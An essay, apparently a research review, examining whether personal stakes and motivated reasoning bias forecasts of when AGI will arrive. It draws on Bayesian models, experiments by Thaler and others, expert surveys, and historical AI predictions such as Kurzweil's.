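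Feedback might help less than people would hope. The football fans had new results every week, while a person who forecasts AGI can learn only from events that come sooner, such as benchmark scores. If AI forecasters learn as the fans did, they may get better at predicting which abilities will come first but still expect all of them too early or too late.

It is also much easier to know what a football fan wants than what an AI researcher wants, because a researcher's motives can conflict. The experiments make it plausible that such motives affect forecasts, but predicting the direction of the effect requires knowing which motive is strongest.

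Experimenters cannot randomly assign people a lifelong stake in an outcome. The football fans had strong, lasting loyalties and the would-be parents had family plans before the studies began. It is therefore harder to show that a stake caused the bias in studies where the stake is more like an AI researcher's.

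## How motivated reasoning can be told apart from honest disagreement

Two honest people can read the same evidence and still disagree, because they started with different beliefs. To detect motivated reasoning, one needs to know what an honest person with the same starting beliefs would have concluded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing beliefs in response to evidence, gives the answer. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

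odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence, or likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds a factor for motive:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence × motive

The motive factor is 1 for an honest reasoner and more than 1 for someone who leans towards a claim because they like it. In Thaler's model, it depends on how much more attractive the claim is than its opposite and how susceptible the person is to that attraction. Someone who is not susceptible has a motive factor of 1, however much they want the claim to be true.

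Suppose the claim is that AGI will arrive before 2040, and a new study would be twice as probable if AGI came later. Three forecasters read it:

| Forecaster | Odds before | Strength of evidence | Motive | Odds after | Chance of AGI before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, started undecided | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 33% |
| Hopeful, started undecided | 1 | ½ | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Honest, already expected early AGI | 2 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 50% |

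The last two give the same forecast, so nobody could tell from the forecast alone which of them is biased. An undecided but honest forecaster who thought the study was worthless would also say 50%.

More evidence can reveal motivated reasoning, depending on how the motive works. Suppose four more independent studies appear, each as strong as the first. The honest forecaster who started at two to one ends with odds of 2 × (½)⁵, or 1 to 16, which is a 6% chance. If hope distorts how the other forecaster reads every study, that forecaster is still at 50%. But if hope doubled the odds once, before any of the studies appeared, both forecasters are now at 6% and have agreed at every step. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that almost no design could detect this second kind of motive. They consider it less harmful in the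 long run, because enough evidence would lead people with different motives toward the same view.

### Why the older experiments are hard to interpret

Many experiments on motivated reasoning show people evidence that fits or conflicts with their politics, then measure how readily they accept it. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, question what such experiments show about climate change, where motivated reasoning is a popular explanation for why Democrats and Republicans disagree. People who sincerely want the truth but trust different sources would also respond differently to the same report. The usual evidence therefore cannot separate motivated reasoning from honest differences in trust, though motivated reasoning may still be common.

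Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, trace the problem to two common designs. In "Outcome Switching", researchers describe the same method to everyone but change whether its conclusion suits the reader. In "Party Cues", they change only which party endorses the information. In both, researchers randomly assign people to a version, which normally allows them to say what caused a difference, but in these designs the version affects more than the reader's motive.

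*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) discusses an experiment in which participants took a short reasoning test and then judged whether it was a valid measure of open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others had read that climate sceptics do. Participants on the left thought the test more valid when they had read that people who accept climate change score higher, and participants on the right thought so when they had read that sceptics do. But someone who has met mostly thoughtful people on their own side has an honest reason to doubt a test that ranks that side lower. Swapping the result changed both how pleasant it was and how well it fitted such a person's experience, so either could explain the judgments. The gun-control experiment on numeracy has the same weakness.

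The same problem would arise with AI. Researchers could show programmers an invented study in which AI tools make programmers either 30% faster or 30% slower. Those who hope for early AGI might find fault with the study only when it reports a slowdown. Yet many of them probably use the tools every day, and someone who has seen their own work speed up should be more surprised by a slowdown than someone who has never tried the tools.

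People can also criticise evidence and still be moved by it. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, cited by Tappin and colleagues, women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They judged the research more harshly than other readers did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Likewise, a forecaster who complains about every new benchmark might still be revising their forecast in response to each one.

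Tappin and colleagues avoided these problems by giving people evidence of known strength. In their first experiment, 501 Americans rated the chance that each of 16 political statements was true. After each rating, the word TRUE or FALSE appeared, and participants knew it was correct two times out of three. TRUE should therefore double a person's odds and FALSE should halve them. Someone who started at 40% should move to 57% after TRUE and to 25% after FALSE, whatever their politics. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to these correct answers and showed little sign of being more politically biased.

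### Thaler's fake news experiment

Thaler's experiment goes further and uses messages from which an honest reasoner should learn nothing about whether to trust their source. About 1,000 Americans took part online in 2018. On each question they went through three steps:

1. They estimated a number, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They had to choose a median, so that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be higher or lower.
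2. A message told them that the answer was higher than their estimate, or that it was lower. It came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. They did not know which.
3. They gave the chance, from 0 to 10 out of 10, that the message came from True News. Accurate answers improved their odds of winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose someone's median estimate of the murder rate is 50 per million, so they think the true rate is equally likely to be higher or lower. They receive a message of "higher" or "lower" from either True News, which reports the truth, or Fake News, which reports the opposite. They should expect each source to report "higher" with 50% probability, so the message gives no evidence about which source sent it. An honest reasoner should therefore trust "higher" and "lower" equally.

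The method works because each message is built around the recipient's own estimate. A Democrat and a Republican may start with very different estimates, but neither has an honest reason to prefer one message over the other. Stubbornness cannot explain a preference either, because people who cling to their first opinion of the sources, or who learn too little from evidence in general, would still treat both messages alike.

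Across nine political topics, participants in Thaler's experiment thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was larger for stronger partisans and appeared on eight of the nine topics. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants, after registering the main predictions in advance, and found the same pattern.

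Average trust in these messages was 57%, so it was about 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. In the odds model, this is a motive factor of roughly 1.2, which would raise the honest forecast of 33% in the example above to about 38%, not 50%. But if a wish distorted four separate pieces of evidence this much, it would roughly double the odds (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). This calculation assumes that people distort informative evidence as much as they distorted Thaler's messages, which the experiment did not test.

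Thaler also tested three other explanations. The first was that participants misunderstood what a median is, but the gap was similar among estimates exactly halfway between a person's upper and lower bounds, where that mistake should matter little. The second was that they gave extreme estimates on purpose to make the messages easier to judge, but they did not score differently in the first round, before they knew a message was coming. The third was that they only wanted to cheer for their party, but that would have given them no reason to move their estimates further in its favour after the message, as they did on average.

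A harder explanation to rule out is that seeing the question again made people think about it more carefully, which led them to answers that suited their party. They spent about 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome messages, so they at least didn't think longer about one kind than the other.

Thaler's follow-up paper, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), tested whether people also trust a message more simply because the world would be better if it were true. The questions covered topics such as infant mortality and how many children survive leukaemia. Among more than 1,500 participants, good news had no detectable effect. They rated it 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. In the same research, people trusted messages 5.3 points more when the news suited their party, and 8.5 points more when it said they had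 performed better than expected.

AI forecasters hope for different things, and those hopes may not bias their forecasts equally. Thaler's result suggests that wanting AI to cure other people's diseases may not bias a forecast much. The wish to have been right is closer to the questions about people's own performance, where the effect was largest. Thaler did not test people's hopes for their own survival, which is much more personal than the survival rate of strangers.

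### Beliefs that move too much

Another approach is to track how a person's forecast changes over time, which doesn't require judging how strong the evidence was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

For a yes-or-no question, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. If a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

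(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

An honest forecast already equals the average of the forecasts that might replace it, as in Carlsmith's argument about new models. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, so average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty.

For example, suppose someone forecasts the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. Before the first toss, the forecast is 25%, so the uncertainty is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0%, for a movement of (¼)² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

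Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move them a lot on others, which suggests a lasting personal habit.

It would be hard to detect motivated reasoning in a single AI forecaster with this test. For an honest person who starts at 50%, there is less than a 5% chance that total movement, the sum of the squared changes in their forecast, will exceed 2.69. A change of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04. Someone whose estimated probability of AGI before 2040 rose or fell by 20 points every month could therefore continue for more than five years before failing the test.

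Revising a timeline too much isn't necessarily a sign of motivated reasoning. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI forecasters see a steady stream of new models and test scores, most of which are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, so they might revise too much without wanting any particular answer. Frequent revision doesn't by itself suggest bias either. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) found that people who update in small steps are better forecasters.

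The test could also miss a biased forecaster. It detects forecasts that keep returning towards 50%, but a wish would more likely move them steadily in one direction. If many forecasts all went from 50% to 75%, something would clearly be wrong, yet they would pass because 2*p* − 1 is zero at 50%. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that detecting such a drift requires a different test. Their method also needs probabilities. It cannot show that a series of expected dates is unreasonable, since any such series could be a sensible response to some sequence of news.

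### Why "always 20 years away" does not prove bias

Honest forecasts of when AI will arrive can move back a year with every year that passes. So if AI is always 20 years away, as sceptics say, forecasters may look as if they are clinging to a hope when they are reasoning honestly.

Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half when

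*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5

Someone might believe that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Their median forecast is then about 14 years away, and their average wait is 1 / 0.05 = 20 years. If a year passes without AGI, both figures stay the same because the yearly chance hasn't changed. This person could truthfully say every year that they expect to wait 20 years on average.

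Forecasts for a fixed deadline behave differently:

| Start of year, with no AGI so far | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | mid-2040 | 51% |
| 2032 | mid-2045 | 37% |
| 2037 | mid-2050 | 19% |

The falling chance is not a sign of bias. In 2027 there was also a 22.6% chance that AGI would arrive within five years, which would have raised the forecast to 100%. The weighted average of the two possibilities, 22.6% × 100% + 77.4% × 37%, is still 51%. Counting how often forecasters revise up or down is therefore weak evidence about bias, because many small decreases can balance a rare large increase.

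It would be more suspicious if the forecaster's probability of arrival by the end of 2040 did not fall as that date approached. A forecaster who still gave 51% at the start of 2032 would need to assume a 7.7% chance of arrival in each remaining year, given that it had not already happened. By 2037, that yearly chance would have to be 16%. Impressive progress could justify the increase, but without it the forecaster would seem to be clinging to the date.

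The same check works for other beliefs about the hazard, because a forecaster's initial distribution determines how far the median should move if no other evidence arrives. Suppose that in January 2027 someone thinks AGI will arrive within 20 years and is equally likely to come at any time in that period. Their median is January 2037. If AGI has not arrived by then, half the period is left and the median should move to January 2042. They would need some evidence that AGI is further off than they thought to justify moving it to 2047, which is again ten years away.

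Repeated failures of confident forecasts are stronger evidence of error. If someone gives a 90% chance of AGI within ten years, and repeats that forecast at the start of each of the next two decades, the chance of all three failing is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, by their own estimates. Even a forecast of a constant 5% chance each year eventually becomes doubtful, since it implies a less than 5% chance of sixty years without AGI. But such failures show only that the forecasts were too early, and a forecaster who didn't want AGI could make the same error because of a mistaken theory of intelligence.

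AI forecasters all live through the same events, so one surprising breakthrough could lead a thousand of them to move their dates earlier in good faith. Those changes would not be a thousand independent signs of bias. To find a steady drift, researchers would need forecasts of many separate milestones, including some that AI had reached and some it had not.

### Tests for AI forecasters

Researchers could adapt several of these methods to people who forecast AI. They would first have to ask each participant, in private, which dates they hope for and why. Otherwise a critic could choose a motive afterwards to fit the results.

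One method would be to compare how forecasters respond to good and bad news. Before an important test result came out, researchers would ask forecasters for their chance of AGI before 2035, and what it would be after a strong or weak result. Someone might answer 30% now, 40% after a strong result and 20% after a weak one. If people who hope for early AGI gave those answers but tended to move to 45% after strong results and only to 27% after weak ones, that would suggest bias, especially if people who hope for late AGI did the opposite.

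Experiments of this kind have had mixed results elsewhere. Thaler lists three studies in which people responded more to good news than to bad and five that found no such evidence. People tend to respond too little to any informative news, which can hide a smaller effect of motive. With AI, a real result would also contain details that nobody had considered when they made their plans, and forecasters could honestly disagree about them. Stating a plan in advance might also make people stick to it, and so hide a bias they would normally show. Using evidence of known accuracy, as Tappin and colleagues did in their experiment, would remove disagreement about its strength, but real news about AI never comes with a known probability of being right.

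A second test would follow people whose personal stake in AI timelines changes. Researchers could collect forecasts from several hundred people every few months and record when they joined or left an AI company, or had a child. They would compare each person with similar colleagues who had no such change. If people who left AI companies moved their median forecast from 2032 to 2037 while colleagues who stayed moved theirs from 2032 to 2034, the difference linked to leaving would be three years.

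People who leave an AI company may forecast a later arrival of AGI for honest reasons. Some may leave because they have already come to expect AGI later, so a study would need forecasts recorded well before they thought of leaving. A new job also brings new information, colleagues and professional rewards. It would help to compare applicants who narrowly won or lost a grant, since the outcome depends partly on luck. Having a child usually brings no inside knowledge of AI, but it could make a parent long for better medicine or fear a dangerous future. If parents' forecasts changed, that would show that something about parenthood mattered, but not which feeling caused the change.

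Thaler's method would be the cleanest of these tests, but researchers could not use it to ask when AGI will arrive, because it requires a question whose answer is already known. They could instead ask about numbers that only they knew, such as a new model's unpublished score on a difficult test. Each forecaster would give a median estimate and then be told, by a source of unknown reliability, that the score was higher or lower. If those who hope for early AGI trusted "higher" more than "lower", their prior beliefs about AI could not explain the difference.

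A panel of ordinary size would be large enough. Thaler's main result came from about 7,900 answers. If LEAP's 339 experts answered nine questions each, they would give about 3,050 answers, and if those varied about as much as Thaler's, the standard error would be about one percentage point. A five-point gap would then be easy to see if most of the experts preferred one direction. Finding no gap could mean either that the experts were unbiased or that the researchers had misjudged what the experts wanted. A gap would show a bias about test scores, which might not extend to dates decades away, and it might come from pride in an earlier forecast rather than from hope.

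A fourth test would check whether the order in which people receive information changes their conclusions. Under Bayes' rule, it should not. Little and Nunnari used this fact in two experiments on real ballot proposals, each with 1,500 Americans. In the first, support for a proposal was about 12 percentage points higher when politicians from a person's own party endorsed it than when politicians from the other party did. The effect was no larger when people saw the endorsement before the arguments than when they saw it after. Party loyalty did not seem to change how they read the arguments, so they may have treated the endorsement as useful information.

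In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Those assigned to argue for it ended up more supportive of it than those assigned to argue against it. The gap was about 7 points when people learned their side after reading the information, and about 12 points when they learned it before. Knowing their side in advance appears to have changed how people took in the facts.

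Researchers could ask AI forecasters to write a case for or against AGI before 2035, and tell half of them their side before they read the evidence and the other half afterward. This would not measure the effect of a career, because the role would be assigned and would last perhaps an hour. People can also remember information better when they know in advance what they will use it for, even if they don't care which side is right. Still, if the effect of knowing their side first carried over to forecasters' careers, those who regularly defend a date in public might be more prone to bias than those who only fill in surveys, whichever date they defend. Little and Nunnari similarly speculate that politicians and activists may be more biased than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing.

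## Whether people with more at stake give earlier dates

A simple way to look for bias is to compare forecasters who probably have different amounts at stake, such as old and young people, or AI developers and economists. These comparisons can't separate motives from other causes as well as an experiment can, because the groups also differ in what they know and how they came to their jobs. But much of the data already exists.

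### Age and the hope of living to see AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the Maes-Garreau law, which ties predicted dates to the forecaster's lifespan. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the organisation now called MIRI. Of these, 95 concerned when human-level AI would arrive. Few included a median, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single date, using the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance or the midpoint of their range.

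For 55 of the predictions, the two researchers could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that date with the forecaster's date for AI. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22%), and some of those may be coincidences. A 50-year-old who expects to live to 80 and thinks AI is 30 years away fits the law even if hope had no influence on the forecast.

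An earlier version of the analysis, by Sotala, assumed that everyone would live to 80 and that anyone already older was at the end of their life. It used only each person's earliest prediction, which left 46 predictions. The predicted date for AI fell before the forecaster's expected death in 19 of them and after it in 27. This counts against even Kelly's weaker form of the law, which says that most favourable predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

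AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the same data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions. In the resulting 65 predictions, the correlation between a person's age and the number of years they thought AI would take was −0.017. If everyone had the same life expectancy and predicted AI for the year of their death, the correlation would be −1, because each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year.

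Suppose the standard deviation is 15 years for ages in the data and 20 years for predicted waits. A correlation of −0.017 would then mean that a 60-year-old expects AI about eight months sooner, on average, than a 30-year-old. But with so few predictions, the true difference could be as much as ten years.

Other things could also hide an effect of age. A few people predicted extremely distant dates, which pull the average prediction to 2067, thirty years after the median. Such outliers can easily distort a correlation. Older researchers may have become cautious after AI funding collapsed in the 1980s, which would offset some of the effect of hope. The data therefore count strongly against the pattern Maes reported, at least for human-level AI, but they do not rule out a modest bias.

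### The mistaken claim about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions. Of the 62 expert predictions they counted, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. If this result had been right, it would have suggested that neither knowledge of AI nor a career in it had much effect on the dates people gave.

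But *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the result came from a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column showing who was an expert, but it did have one showing how each person had reached their prediction. One of the eight possible labels in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both agree that the finding rests on an error.

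The mistake put some people in both groups. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, each counted as an expert for one prediction and a non-expert for another. Only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously wrong about expertise, but Grace considered another 30 doubtful for other reasons.

Armstrong then compared the predictions by the forecaster's field, and this time the groups looked different, though they were tiny. AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions in that last group put AI more than 75 years away.

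### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Number of predictions | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers presumably have more of their lives invested in AGI than other AI researchers do, and their median forecast is 18 years earlier. About 85% of them gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher did.

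Part of the gap might come from when people made their predictions. They made them over a period of at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier. People in this data tended to predict AI a similar number of years ahead regardless of when they wrote. If the typical AGI researcher wrote in 2005 and the typical AI researcher in 2010, that alone could account for about five years of the 18-year gap.

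Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers three explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may know more about how close AGI is. They may also underestimate how long their own project will take, as people usually do (the planning fallacy). Or optimists may be more likely to choose AGI research. Grace finds it hard to imagine that this selection effect plays no part.

In principle, each explanation should produce a different pattern in the data. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same proportion, so that 20 years became 10 and 60 became 30. Selection would make AGI researchers look like the most optimistic part of the AI field. Greater knowledge might bring their dates closer together, or rule out some dates that other people still considered likely. But with so few predictions, the three patterns look much alike, and all of them roughly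 fit the data, as would wishful thinking.

All of these predictions were public statements, and people with surprising views or a cause to promote may be more likely to make them. AI Impacts compared the statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest roughly agreed with them. The difference was around a decade overall. For AGI researchers, though, one set of interviews gave a median two years earlier than the statements, and one survey gave a median seven years later. Someone who reads only public statements will probably think that researchers expect AI sooner than they do.

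### Safety researchers who want AGI later

People who work on AGI may hope for it, so their early dates could reflect wishful thinking. Safety researchers are more informative, because many of them would like AGI to come later. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents chose when "we should build AGI", from never to as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

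Participants also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average ratings for two of them bear on timelines:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers rejected the idea that AGI is far away more firmly than anyone else. If they simply believed what they wanted to be true, they should have been the most willing to agree with it, so their rejection is evidence against desirability bias, at least as the main influence on their views.

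The safety researchers' answers are not evidence against a bias that comes from wanting one's work to matter. If they agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, they would be calling their own jobs pointless. The statement that AGI needs new methods is less of a threat, since someone could agree with it and still want to prepare for AGI. Safety researchers differed from the others on that statement too, so they probably do expect AGI sooner and were not just defending their work. But wanting their work to matter could have influenced both answers.

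Selection could also explain the result, because few people who think AGI is too distant to worry about would go into AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the survey had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble the field as a whole.

The survey also included very few safety researchers. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten out of 111. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and the percentages Field gives for each career fit a total of 86, which would mean eight safety researchers. Their average ratings are all exact sevenths (1.86 is 13/7, for example), so probably only seven of them rated the statements. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the gap of 1.3 points between them and the academics is about two and a half standard errors. The direction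 of the gap is therefore fairly secure, but its true size could be anything from 0.3 to 2.3 points.

In the whole sample, the date people wanted AGI was strongly correlated with how seriously they took the risk. Field's appendix compares the preferred date with several beliefs about control. For example, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, while those who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8. These beliefs may have produced their wishes, since anyone who thinks AGI would be hard to control has good reason to want it later. Their forecasts may also have influenced their wishes, since expecting AGI early can make a person hope for a delay.

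The statement about AGI being too far away is also a poor substitute for a date. Two people who both expect AGI in 2060 could disagree about it if only one of them thinks 2060 is too far off to worry about.

### Professions, superforecasters and company leaders

LEAP asks people in different professions for actual forecasts. If working in AI led people to give earlier dates, the panel's industry experts should expect faster progress than its economists. In the first three surveys, in 2025, the researchers compared every pair of professions on each question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so there may be some real differences, but the researchers found no sign that industry experts were generally more optimistic or economists more sceptical.

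This is some of the best evidence against a large effect of careers. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so even if those 20 expected AGI a decade earlier than everyone else, the median for all 76 might hardly move. Many of the questions were also about topics such as drug sales or self-driving taxis, which people may care about less than the arrival of AGI.

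Most superforecasters probably have less invested in AI than the experts do. In the 2025 surveys they predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, which fits the idea that a stake in AI makes people optimistic. The pattern had partly reversed by spring 2026, when the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

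Superforecasters had also changed their minds more. On the ten-level scale of AI's importance by 2040, their average forecast rose by 0.39 levels in nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts. If their careers had made the experts too optimistic, that would not easily explain why people without such careers overtook them after less than a year of news. A reluctance to abandon earlier views would explain it better, although superforecasters may be quicker to revise in general.

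The leaders of AI companies probably have the most at stake, and their dates are among the earliest. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That month OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Both dates are about two decades earlier than the median LEAP expert's.

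One would expect this pattern if having more at stake made forecasts earlier, but several other things about these leaders would produce it too. They see unreleased models, and they need to attract investors and staff, which gives them a reason to state early dates. People who expected AGI in 2080 would also have had little reason to found or run a company to build it. The leaders use looser definitions than LEAP does, and newspapers are more likely to quote striking dates.

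### Seniority, region and interest in the subject

Researchers with long careers in AI have invested more in the field and, being older on average, have less time left to see it succeed. If personal stakes matter much, both should lead them to give earlier dates. Grace and colleagues found that neither the time people had spent in their field nor how often their work had been cited had a significant effect on when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task. They divided people into four groups of only 36 to 65 on each measure, so they could easily have missed a difference of several years.

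The region where people had studied mattered more. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also gave earlier dates than North American graduates in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023). There is no obvious reason why they should have more at stake, and they do not seem to be simply more hopeful. Their median chance of an extremely good outcome was higher than the North Americans' (15% against 10%), but on a separate question they also gave a higher chance of human extinction or something similarly bad (10% against 5%). Two groups can therefore differ by a decade without any known difference in what they stand to gain, which is a reason not to read too much into the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues.

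Most people in these surveys had not thought much about timelines, and only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive. People who choose to forecast AI progress give much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected such machines by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. The corresponding 50% date in the 2023 survey was 2047.

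News could account for some of this difference, since the survey's 50% date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But the forecasters were also unusual. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, so long careers can hardly explain their dates. Three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Like the safety researchers, they expected AI early but didn't see it as purely good.

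### Measuring stakes and forecasts together

None of these studies measured both a personal stake and a forecast in the same people. Field surveyed people about what they wanted but did not ask them for a date. The other studies used age, profession or seniority as a substitute for the stake.

Existing data would allow a closer test. AI Impacts has suggested checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it soon. The anonymous responses to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are public and include both answers. The survey has 1,714 usable forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task, and almost everyone surveyed also said how good or bad the result would be. More than 1,600 people probably answered both questions, which is enough to detect even a weak correlation.

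The survey also asked 675 people what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. If the survey assigned its questions independently, roughly 400 of these people also forecast a date. Anyone with the data could check whether those who chose faster progress expect these machines sooner. Comparing respondents who gave similar answers about the risks would allow for people whose forecasts had shaped their preferences.

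The results would still provide little evidence about personal stakes, because both questions are about society or humanity as a whole. A researcher with a serious illness might want slower progress for everyone's sake and still be counting on AI to find a cure in time.

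## Whose AI forecasts have come true

If a personal stake biases forecasts, people who share that stake should tend to miss in the same direction. Nobody can check this for AGI yet, but since the 1950s people have been predicting when AI would reach smaller milestones. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic, but over the past five years or so most groups have underestimated progress.

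### The first decades

In 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of the problems they listed, such as making machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call the proposal wildly inaccurate but think it would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time.

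The four researchers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Marvin Minsky, who had worked on neural networks. Some of the group had built computers or programming languages. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly skilled people, and there was little reason yet to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. The researchers were asking for funding, which gave them a motive to sound optimistic, but they also had honest reasons for optimism.

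Later forecasts gave dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation. All three had built careers on AI, so their errors were in the direction we would expect if hope had influenced them. But these few forecasts are famous partly because they were so wrong, so they may not be typical.

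Critics of AI made mistakes too. Armstrong and colleagues credit the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus with correctly predicting, in a 1965 paper, that decent chess computers were still a long way off, though people often remember him for claiming that computers could never play good chess. Whether his prediction was correct depends on what counts as decent, since he lost to a chess program in 1967.

Dreyfus also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. This still looked right in 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues described his criticisms as astoundingly prescient. Language models now handle ambiguous sentences routinely, so the claim has turned out to be wrong.

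### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, whose hopes for a longer life depend on advanced AI arriving early, has made far more predictions that other people can check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains 172 predictions for 2009. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false, and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

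Nine volunteers whom Armstrong recruited directly rated Kurzweil's predictions, and 42% of their ratings were true or weakly true, while 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, from a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil's own counts were 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

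Kurzweil had reasons to want a good score. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course. Vague wording could also explain some of the difference. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil seemed to count a chip with several processors as several computers, which most people would not.

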